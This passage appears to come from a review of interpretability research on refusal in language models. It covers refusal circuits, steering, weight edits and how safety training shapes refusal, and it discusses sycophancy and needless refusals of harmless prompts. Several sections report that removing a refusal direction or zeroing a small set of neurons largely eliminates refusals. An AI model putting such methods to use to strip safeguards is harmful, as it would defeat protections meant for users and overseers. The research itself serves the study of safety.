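| 21,605 | not tested | 86.5% |

The single-search circuits in the first three rows contain the highest-scoring edges, whether or not these form complete paths. The last row shows the smallest connected circuit found with similar faithfulness, and it has about twice as many edges as the two-stage circuit.

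The difference also appeared in the model's full answers. The model refused 98.4% of the 64 prompts normally and 31.3% with the refusal direction removed. It refused 90.6% when only the two-stage circuit was kept clean, and 51.6% when only the single-search circuit of the same size was. In the earlier test of the 3,000 edges, the model refused only 6.3% of prompts with the direction removed, so refusal rates are comparable only within each experiment.

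Part of the reduction in edges probably comes from how they are counted. If 50 early components each affect 40 later ones, a single search needs 2,000 edges to connect them. In a two-stage circuit, the early components write to one activation at the split and the later ones read from it, which takes only 90 edges. The corruption removes the refusal direction, so it may also favour a search organised around that direction. The two-stage circuit describes this experiment more compactly, but we can't infer from this that the model itself computes refusal in two stages.

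### Sycophancy as a comparison

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They asked the same model the same questions under instructions to be sycophantic or not, and took the difference between its mean activations in the two cases as the sycophancy direction.

Steering against sycophancy acted through a small circuit, as it had for refusal. The circuit contained 2,998 edges, about 4% of the candidates, and had a faithfulness of 91.6%. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering lowered the mean sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and steering only through the circuit lowered it to 39.4. Blocking the circuit returned the score to 80.0.

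The earlier half of the computation was much less compact. For the direction taken from the model's answers, the largest connected circuit tested, with 14,656 edges, rebuilt only 77% of the coordinate's change. For a similar direction taken from the prompt, it took 16,451 edges to rebuild more than 85%.

They then tested how much of the natural difference between the two instructions depends on the coordinate. The metric compared the model's preference for stored sycophantic answers with its preference for ordinary ones. Starting from the sycophantic run, they replaced parts of the activation at one layer with values from the other run:

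| Part replaced | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate | 29.7% |
| Everything except the coordinate | 48.5% |
| The whole activation | 80.8% |

The coordinate matters, but most of the difference depends on the rest of the activation. A circuit search comparing the two instructions themselves gave a similar result. Corrupting a circuit of 9,776 edges removed the whole effect, but keeping only that circuit preserved 17% of it. This would be expected if the behaviour needs many parts at once, as in a logical AND. Preserving 77% of the effect took 99,979 edges.

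The experiments don't quite support the conclusion that refusal is simpler than sycophancy. Sycophancy looked most complex in tests that compared two natural instructions, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not run the same tests for refusal. Comparing harmful and harmless requests might show that refusal also depends on much more than one coordinate. The experiments on both behaviours also used a single model.

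### Control and natural computation

The sycophancy results show that a circuit can transmit almost all of an intervention's effect and still explain little of how the behaviour normally arises. The later layers respond to the change in the coordinate, but the model normally uses other signals too.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a larger gap on two simpler tasks: changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating from English to Spanish in a Llama model. They built a steering vector for each task from the outputs of attention heads on prompts with correct examples. They then tried to restore the task on prompts with the examples shuffled so that inputs no longer matched outputs.

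If steering recreates the state the model naturally uses, copying the natural activation into the same place should also work. Shih and colleagues found that this copying had less than 2% of the effect of copying the activations at that layer and all later ones. The steering vectors had 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change. When the researchers scaled the vectors down to the natural size, the vectors had little effect. Shih and colleagues had chosen settings where steering worked well, so these two cases don't show how often steering works when copying the natural activation doesn't.

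They also give an example of an intervention that does enter the model's own computation. They trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then changed the model's internal representation of one state without changing the written text. On two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random changes of the same kind. The model used the new value as a state in its later computation, rather than just becoming more likely to give a particular answer.

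For refusal, restoring the coordinate comes closest to this standard, because it uses the value from an ordinary run rather than an arbitrary steering strength. It is better evidence about natural refusals than the transmission circuit, although it repairs damage that was introduced artificially. A stronger test would exchange the coordinate between matched harmful and harmless requests and check whether the model then refuses for reasons that fit the request.

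### Installing refusal inside a circuit

Researchers can also use a circuit to decide which weights to train. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, made chat models refuse more requests in a chosen category, such as crime or legal advice, by changing less than 5% of their weights:

1. Use EAP-IG to score the output channels of the MLPs, which are the individual entries that each MLP adds to the residual stream, and select the top 15% or 20%.
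2. Fine-tune one copy of the model to refuse harmful prompts in the category and another to comply with them, changing only the weights that produce the selected channels.
3. Add a multiple of the difference between the two copies to the original model, so that it moves towards the refusing copy.

The selection uses the absolute size of each score, so it does not rely on the sign, which can be wrong. In its study of refusal, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns that a component's attribution score can be positive when its true effect is negative.

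Across six models and five categories, the unedited models refused 1.0% to 64.6% of the harmful prompts, and the edited ones refused 14.2% to 92.8%. The edits also raised refusals of harmless prompts, from at most 1.4% to between 0.6% and 15.8%. They worked best on crime, hate and sexual content, and less well on health and legal advice, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart.

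Kasliwal and colleagues also tested other abilities in the edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Scores on general knowledge stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores, and scores on maths problems within 2.5. Instruction-following scores fell more in the worst case, by 8.5 points in Llama after the edit for sexual content.

The edits were less selective between categories. On a separate benchmark, editing Llama to refuse requests about crime also raised its refusals from 65% to 100% on legal topics and from 50% to 90% on health. This fits the overlap between the categories' circuits. Any two circuits shared 54% to 61% of the channels that appeared in either one, whereas two random selections of 20% of the channels would share about 11%. However, some of the shared channels may respond to many kinds of text, so a circuit for an unrelated task would be a useful comparison.

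To test whether the choice of channels matters, Kasliwal and colleagues repeated the edit on the lowest-scoring channels and on all the MLP output weights. These are the refusal rates, averaged here over the five categories:

| Weights edited | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Highest-scoring channels | 65.0% | 5.6% | 69.0% | 5.6% |
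| Lowest-scoring channels | 44.7% | 1.3% | 65.4% | 8.2% |
| All MLP outputs | 65.0% | 8.3% | 65.9% | 5.2% |

In Llama, editing only the highest-scoring channels produced the same average refusal of harmful prompts as editing all the MLP outputs, with fewer refusals of harmless ones. The clearest gain was for crime, where refusals of harmless prompts fell from 15.4% to 2.6%. In Gemma, the choice of channels made little difference, and editing even the lowest-scoring ones installed most of the refusal. The comparison between the highest- and lowest-scoring channels favours the highest-scoring ones, because Kasliwal and colleagues chose the strength of the edit for those and reused it for the lowest-scoring ones. They ran each edit with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

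The scores may not measure what makes the model refuse. To compute them, Kasliwal and colleagues gave the model the same harmful request twice, followed once by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. This comparison finds channels that respond to an answer already under way, and other channels may determine how the answer begins. In Llama, most of the selected channels were in the early layers and the last one, with few in the middle layers where the steering studies intervene. The edits show that training can install refusal through these weights. But editing the lowest-scoring channels also worked in Gemma, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the model's original refusals depend on the same weights.

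## How safety training changes the computation of refusal

Safety training could build a new mechanism for refusal, or it could connect existing features from pretraining, such as those for dangerous topics, to the words of a refusal. Crosscoders revealed refusal latents in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to belong only to the chat model, but researchers could also rebuild part of the chat model's refusal direction from the base model's latents. Researchers can test this more directly by checking whether a base model's mechanisms still work after fine-tuning, or by training the same base model in several ways and comparing the results.

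### What carries over from the base model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and fine-tuned versions of several models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first tested factual knowledge by asking each model to label statements as true or false. For pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", they patched residual stream activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one. They did this at every layer and token to map which activations affect the model's answer.

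The maps for Llama's base and chat models had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. This mostly shows that the maps agree at the strongest locations, because Du and colleagues set every effect in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing. The maps still differed at individual locations by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving activations from the base model into the fine-tuned one almost always restored the right answer, but the reverse often failed. Fine-tuning therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones that the base model can't use.

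The base model's truthfulness direction, which is its mean activation on true statements minus its mean on false ones, also worked in the chat model. A classifier built from it labelled the chat model's activations about as accurately as one built from the chat model's own direction, with accuracies differing by less than 4 percentage points on six datasets. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also changed the chat model's answers about as much as adding or subtracting the chat model's own.

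The base model's refusal direction mostly did not work in the chat model. The table gives the refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B's chat model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts, direction removed | Harmless prompts, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A supervised fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
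| The base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction, but the direction they found in the base model did not explain refusal well even in that model. Removing it lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%, although adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 59%. The method compares harmful with harmless prompts, and because the base model refuses only a fifth of the harmful ones, the direction may mostly reflect the prompts' topics.

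A direction of this kind could fail to transfer from the base model to the chat model even if both turn the same signal into a refusal. Suppose both models refuse when the first coordinate of an activation is large, and the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0). In the base model, the two sets of prompts differ mostly in topic, so its direction is (0.2, 1). Removing the component along the base model's direction from the chat activation (5, 0) leaves about (4.8, −1.0), where the first coordinate is still large, so the chat model still refuses. But adding the chat model's direction would raise the first coordinate in both models.

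*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that, in some models, a steering vector from the chat model could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. It concludes that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism in Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, though LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this pattern.

Du and colleagues tested the same Qwen and Gemma pairs in reverse, by removing the base model's direction from the chat model, and count both as failures. In Gemma, this lowered the chat model's refusals of harmful prompts only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen, however, it lowered them from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction. Qwen may be a special case, since its pretraining data may have included instructions and responses.

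In another exception, adding the base model's direction made the supervised Llama model refuse 85% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the chat model. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training may have reduced the chat model's tendency to refuse. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the supervised model comes from a separate project with its own training data.

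### A small change to the MLPs

An earlier paper, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), suggested how a small change in the weights could produce refusal. Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with some text. The combination determines whether an input is unsafe. For example, "design" is harmless with "a bicycle" but not with "a bomb". The models first learned to carry out the tasks, then to output a special null token for unsafe combinations. The second stage used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation or unlearning, which also makes the unwanted response less likely.

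Jain and colleagues studied the change that safety fine-tuning makes to an MLP's first weight matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. They found that this change acted mainly on unsafe inputs and that its output lay mostly along directions the old matrix could not produce. When the model was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions instead, much less of the change's output lay along such directions.

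For example, suppose the old matrix can write only to the first two of three outputs, and the change is

$$\Delta W = u v^{\top}, \qquad u = (0, 0, 1), \quad v = (0, 1)$$

For the safe input (1, 0), $v \cdot x$ is 0, so the change leaves the output unchanged. For the unsafe input (0.4, 0.9), it adds (0, 0, 0.9) to the output. Later layers can then use the third component to detect unsafe inputs.

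As this account predicts, the activations formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs. A single direction, which resembles the refusal direction in chat models, accounted for about 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. Applying only part of $\Delta W$ separated the clusters less. Scaling $\Delta W$ beyond its original size strengthened refusal and had little effect on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

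The account also fits the later finding that restoring 1% to 2% of the weights removed nearly all refusals in two Llama models. But the detailed evidence comes from small models and artificial text. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters when they compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but the differences between those versions include everything the models learned in chat training, not only safety.

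### Choosing neurons without gradients

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, looked for the neurons behind refusal in eight base models and their chat versions, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts $\mathcal{P}^+$ and a set of harmless ones $\mathcal{P}^-$. Record the activation $a_j$ of every MLP neuron $j$ at the last token.
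2. Compute the difference between each neuron's two averages:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}^+|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}^+} a_j(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}^-|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}^-} a_j(x)$$

3. Discard neurons that are among the most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts.
4. Keep the 0.1% of neurons with the largest absolute differences.
5. Set those neurons to zero while the model answers new prompts, and count the refusals.

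Unlike attribution patching, this method uses only the change in activation, so a neuron can score highly even if nothing later in the network depends on it. All the causal evidence comes from the last step. The table gives the refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts before and after it:

| Model | Chat, before | Chat, after | Base, before | Base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
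| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.6% | 26.3% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.7% | 12.1% | 12.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 97.0% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 92.9% | 34.3% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 16.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.7% | 5.1% | 35.4% | 21.2% |

The intervention changed the chat models' average score on a test of general knowledge by no more than one percentage point, so it did not simply damage them. A second experiment chose the neurons using 100 prompts of each kind instead of eight. Refusals fell by 36% to 98% across the eight chat models, and by less than half in two of them.

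Refusals may have fallen less than reported, because Herring and colleagues counted them by keywords. When a language model graded how far the answers complied, scores rose by an average of 31% in Qwen but only 6% in Llama. Many of the Llama answers without a stock refusal phrase were probably still unhelpful. The refusal rates before any intervention are also inconsistent. Llama 3.2 1B refused 43% of prompts in one experiment and 90% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute this to the different prompts used to choose the neurons, but the choice of neurons can't affect a run in which none are changed.

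They conclude that the intervention had no meaningful effect on refusal in base models. Four of the base models already refused only about 5% of prompts or less, so their refusals could hardly fall. In the two largest, refusals fell by 75% and 40% in relative terms. These results are compatible with base models having a weaker version of the same mechanism. Increasing the neurons' activity gives better evidence of a difference between base and chat models. In the examples they give, this strengthened a chat model's refusal but only changed the topic or wording in base models.

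### Old structure or new neurons

Most of the selected neurons were near the end of the network in both the base and chat models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the final three layers contained 82% of the top 200 neurons in the base model and 87% in the chat model. In Qwen 2.5 3B, they contained 72.5% and 58%, respectively. Herring and colleagues infer that fine-tuning turns an existing structure into a gate for refusal.

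However, the neurons that separated prompts about capital cities or subject-verb agreement were about equally concentrated in the late layers, so the pattern is not specific to harm. This concentration may partly come from ranking neurons by raw differences in activation. If late neurons have larger activations, one that rises from 5 to 6 outranks an early one that rises from 0.1 to 0.5, even though the early neuron became five times as active.

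Llama's base and chat models shared only 17 of their top 200 neurons, and Qwen's shared 28. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of 200 from Llama's final three layers would share fewer than two on average. But the experiments still mostly intervened on different neurons in the base and chat models, so they don't show that the same neurons gained a new function. One could test that by intervening on the chat model's refusal neurons in the base model.

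Some neurons seem to keep their role through safety training. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found that refusal-related neurons in four Qwen3 models already separated harmful from harmless prompts before this training. Later training can use this separation as a signal, though separating the prompts is not the same as refusing them.

*SafeEvo* (2026) describes refusal circuits even in models that had only been pretrained. The full models refused 15% to 48% of harmful requests. A circuit with less than 1% of the parameters refused every harmful request when run alone, and disabling it reduced the model's refusals to almost zero. The result from disabling the circuit is better evidence that it controls refusal than the result from running it alone, because a circuit that refused all requests, harmless ones included, would also refuse every harmful one.

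Together with the successful transfers from chat to base models, these results make it unlikely that safety training creates all of refusal. Base models already represent harm, and some can use that representation to refuse. Safety training makes refusal far more reliable, though the neurons involved may change considerably.

### Three training methods on three base models

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't show which kind of training made the difference. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse in three ways:

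- **Imitation** is supervised fine-tuning on good responses.
- **Imitation with reasoning** adds a passage before each response that explains why the request is safe or harmful.
- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines imitation with a penalty that favours a preferred response over a rejected one.

They tested the models on 2,000 disguised harmful requests and on 250 harmless requests that look harmful. They also resampled the prompt pairs 1,000 times to see how stable their rankings of components were. A stability of 1 means that the ranking never changed:

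| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Rank stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (base) | 55.5% | 6.0% | |
| | Imitation | 47.8% | 59.6% | 0.75 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 0.81 |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 0.63 |
| Gemma | None (base) | 59.1% | 0.4% | |
| | Imitation | 44.2% | 36.0% | 0.45 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | 0.93 |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | 0.39 |
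| Qwen | None (base) | 51.2% | 17.2% | |
| | Imitation | 35.3% | 62.4% | 0.79 |
| | With reasoning | 36.6% | 24.0% | 0.90 |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 32.0% | 0.87 |

ORPO gave the best protection against disguised requests in all three models. Imitation alone caused the most needless refusals, and adding reasoning reduced them, almost to zero in Gemma.

### From layers to components

To find the components behind these refusals, Nguyen and colleagues used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and narrowed the search in three steps:

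1. Patch the whole residual stream from the harmless run into the harmful one, one layer at a time, and keep the five layers with the largest exact effects.
2. Use attribution patching to score the MLPs and attention heads in those layers.
3. Patch the MLPs and the five highest-scoring heads exactly.

The metric is the logit difference between the likeliest refusal and compliance tokens, on the usual normalised scale. Since the patches come from the harmless run, a component with a positive effect supports refusal, and one with a negative effect works against it. These are the main results:

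| Model | Imitation | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One head leads (−0.33) | One MLP leads (+0.90) | Effects spread over MLPs |
| Gemma | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs lead (−0.44 and +0.25); heads −0.09 to +0.08 | All similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | MLPs lead and support refusal | One MLP leads (−0.36) | One MLP leads (+0.48); strongest head +0.19 |

In Llama, refusal reportedly shifts from attention heads to MLPs as training adds reasoning or preferences. But after imitation training, the head with the largest effect works against refusal, so it is not the source of the model's refusals. Its effect weakens to −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO.

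The comparison also favours MLPs because an MLP is half of a layer, while an attention head in Llama is one of 32 in the other half. If each of the 32 heads had an effect of 0.03, together they might contribute almost as much as an MLP with an effect of 0.96, but none would stand out. The search can also miss heads whose effects the gradient underestimates, because it patches only the five heads that attribution patching ranks highest.

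The components' similar effects help explain why their ranking was unstable in Gemma after imitation and ORPO, since small changes to the prompts can reorder them. The leading components had effects clearly different from zero in every model, even where the full ranking was unstable.

### Late layers and early layers

The largest layer effects were always near the end of the network, where the residual stream may only carry a result computed earlier. Choosing the five highest-scoring layers therefore tends to select layers from the end of the computation.

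Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left out the early layers, reasoning that these represent harmful concepts from pretraining and do not carry out the refusal. But this assumes part of the answer to whether safety training changes those layers. Eight of the nine trained models already showed a positive effect at the first layer, and the channels that Kasliwal and colleagues selected for refusal in Llama were also mostly in early layers, so the early layers would have been worth examining.

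Their steering experiments are further evidence that the layers chosen by patching are not where refusal is easiest to change. They compared these layers with those where the refusal direction is largest relative to the other activations, which are usually earlier. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering towards refusal at the earlier layers lowered the share of harmful requests answered from 36.0% to 17.2%. Steering at the layers chosen by patching lowered it only from 38.0% to 32.8%. In Qwen trained by imitation, steering at the earlier layers again had a much larger effect, but also halved the general knowledge score.

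### Differences besides the training method

Both the training objective and the data varied in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, although they present it as varying only the objective. Both kinds of imitation used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts about safety. ORPO needs a rejected response for every preferred one, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it by matching the safety prompts with the larger dataset those prompts came from. If that set contained no general harmless prompts, as the description suggests, ORPO had nearly three times as many safety examples and far less training on answering ordinary requests. Either difference could help explain why it blocks more harmful requests.

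The Gemma and Qwen models trained with reasoning write it out before every answer, so the end of the prompt leads into an explanation rather than directly into a refusal. Patches and refusal directions at that position may reflect this change of format. Qwen also ran in its thinking mode for this kind of training but not for the others.

The most consistent finding is that, in all three base models, the refusal directions after imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after training with reasoning. Format could explain this in Gemma and Qwen, but less well in Llama, which often refuses openly harmful requests without first writing out any reasoning. The finding therefore probably reflects a real difference in how the models represent refusal, but not necessarily a separate mechanism for carrying it out.

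The resampling test varies only the prompts. Each combination of model and method comes from a single training run, and training again with a different random seed might produce different leading components. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the same Gemma model twice under the same settings, and its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. Variation of that size could explain why Gemma needlessly refused more often after imitation training (36.0%) than after ORPO (31.6%), but not why it did so much less often after training with reasoning (0.8%).

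The experiments also covered only one size of each model, from 8 to 9 billion parameters. The large differences in behaviour are well supported at that size, but the claim that a particular method moves refusal from attention to MLPs is not, because that pattern appeared only in Llama.

The proposed link between components and jailbreaks is also doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that imitation leaves Llama and Gemma open to requests disguised as role-play because the models' refusals depend on attention heads. But in their results for Gemma, heads and MLPs had similar effects. They also tested only 60 prompts for each type of disguise.

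### The proposed trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe training should achieve three things, and that none of the methods they tested achieves all of them:

- Refusal should not depend on a few components.
- Steering a model towards safety should not damage its other abilities.
- Small, targeted edits should be able to correct its safety behaviour.

Their results for Gemma trained with ORPO come closer to meeting all three than this conclusion suggests. The effects were spread evenly across the components, and steering towards refusal left general knowledge intact. Steering away from refusal reduced needless refusals from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the share of harmful requests answered rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. The model failed only the narrowest test, where steering a single attention head slightly increased needless refusals.

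The argument also relies on drawbacks outside the three conditions. Its objection to ORPO is that the method leads to refusals of harmless requests, but the second condition concerns what steering does to other abilities. Its objection to training with reasoning is that the answers are longer and take more compute to generate, which none of the conditions covers. Llama is a poor test of the second condition because its trained versions scored only 28.5% to 35.5% on general knowledge before any steering, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

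Spreading refusal across many components may make it harder to break, but also harder to correct with a small edit. Suppose a model refuses when a total signal exceeds 5. If ten components each contribute 1, removing any one leaves 9, and the model still refuses. If one component contributes 8 and the rest contribute 2 together, removing that component leaves 2, and the model stops refusing.

This trade-off depends on what counts as a small edit. In Gemma trained with ORPO, steering one head did not help, but steering along one direction in a few layers did. Many components can contribute to the same direction, so refusal may be spread across the network and still respond to a simple correction.
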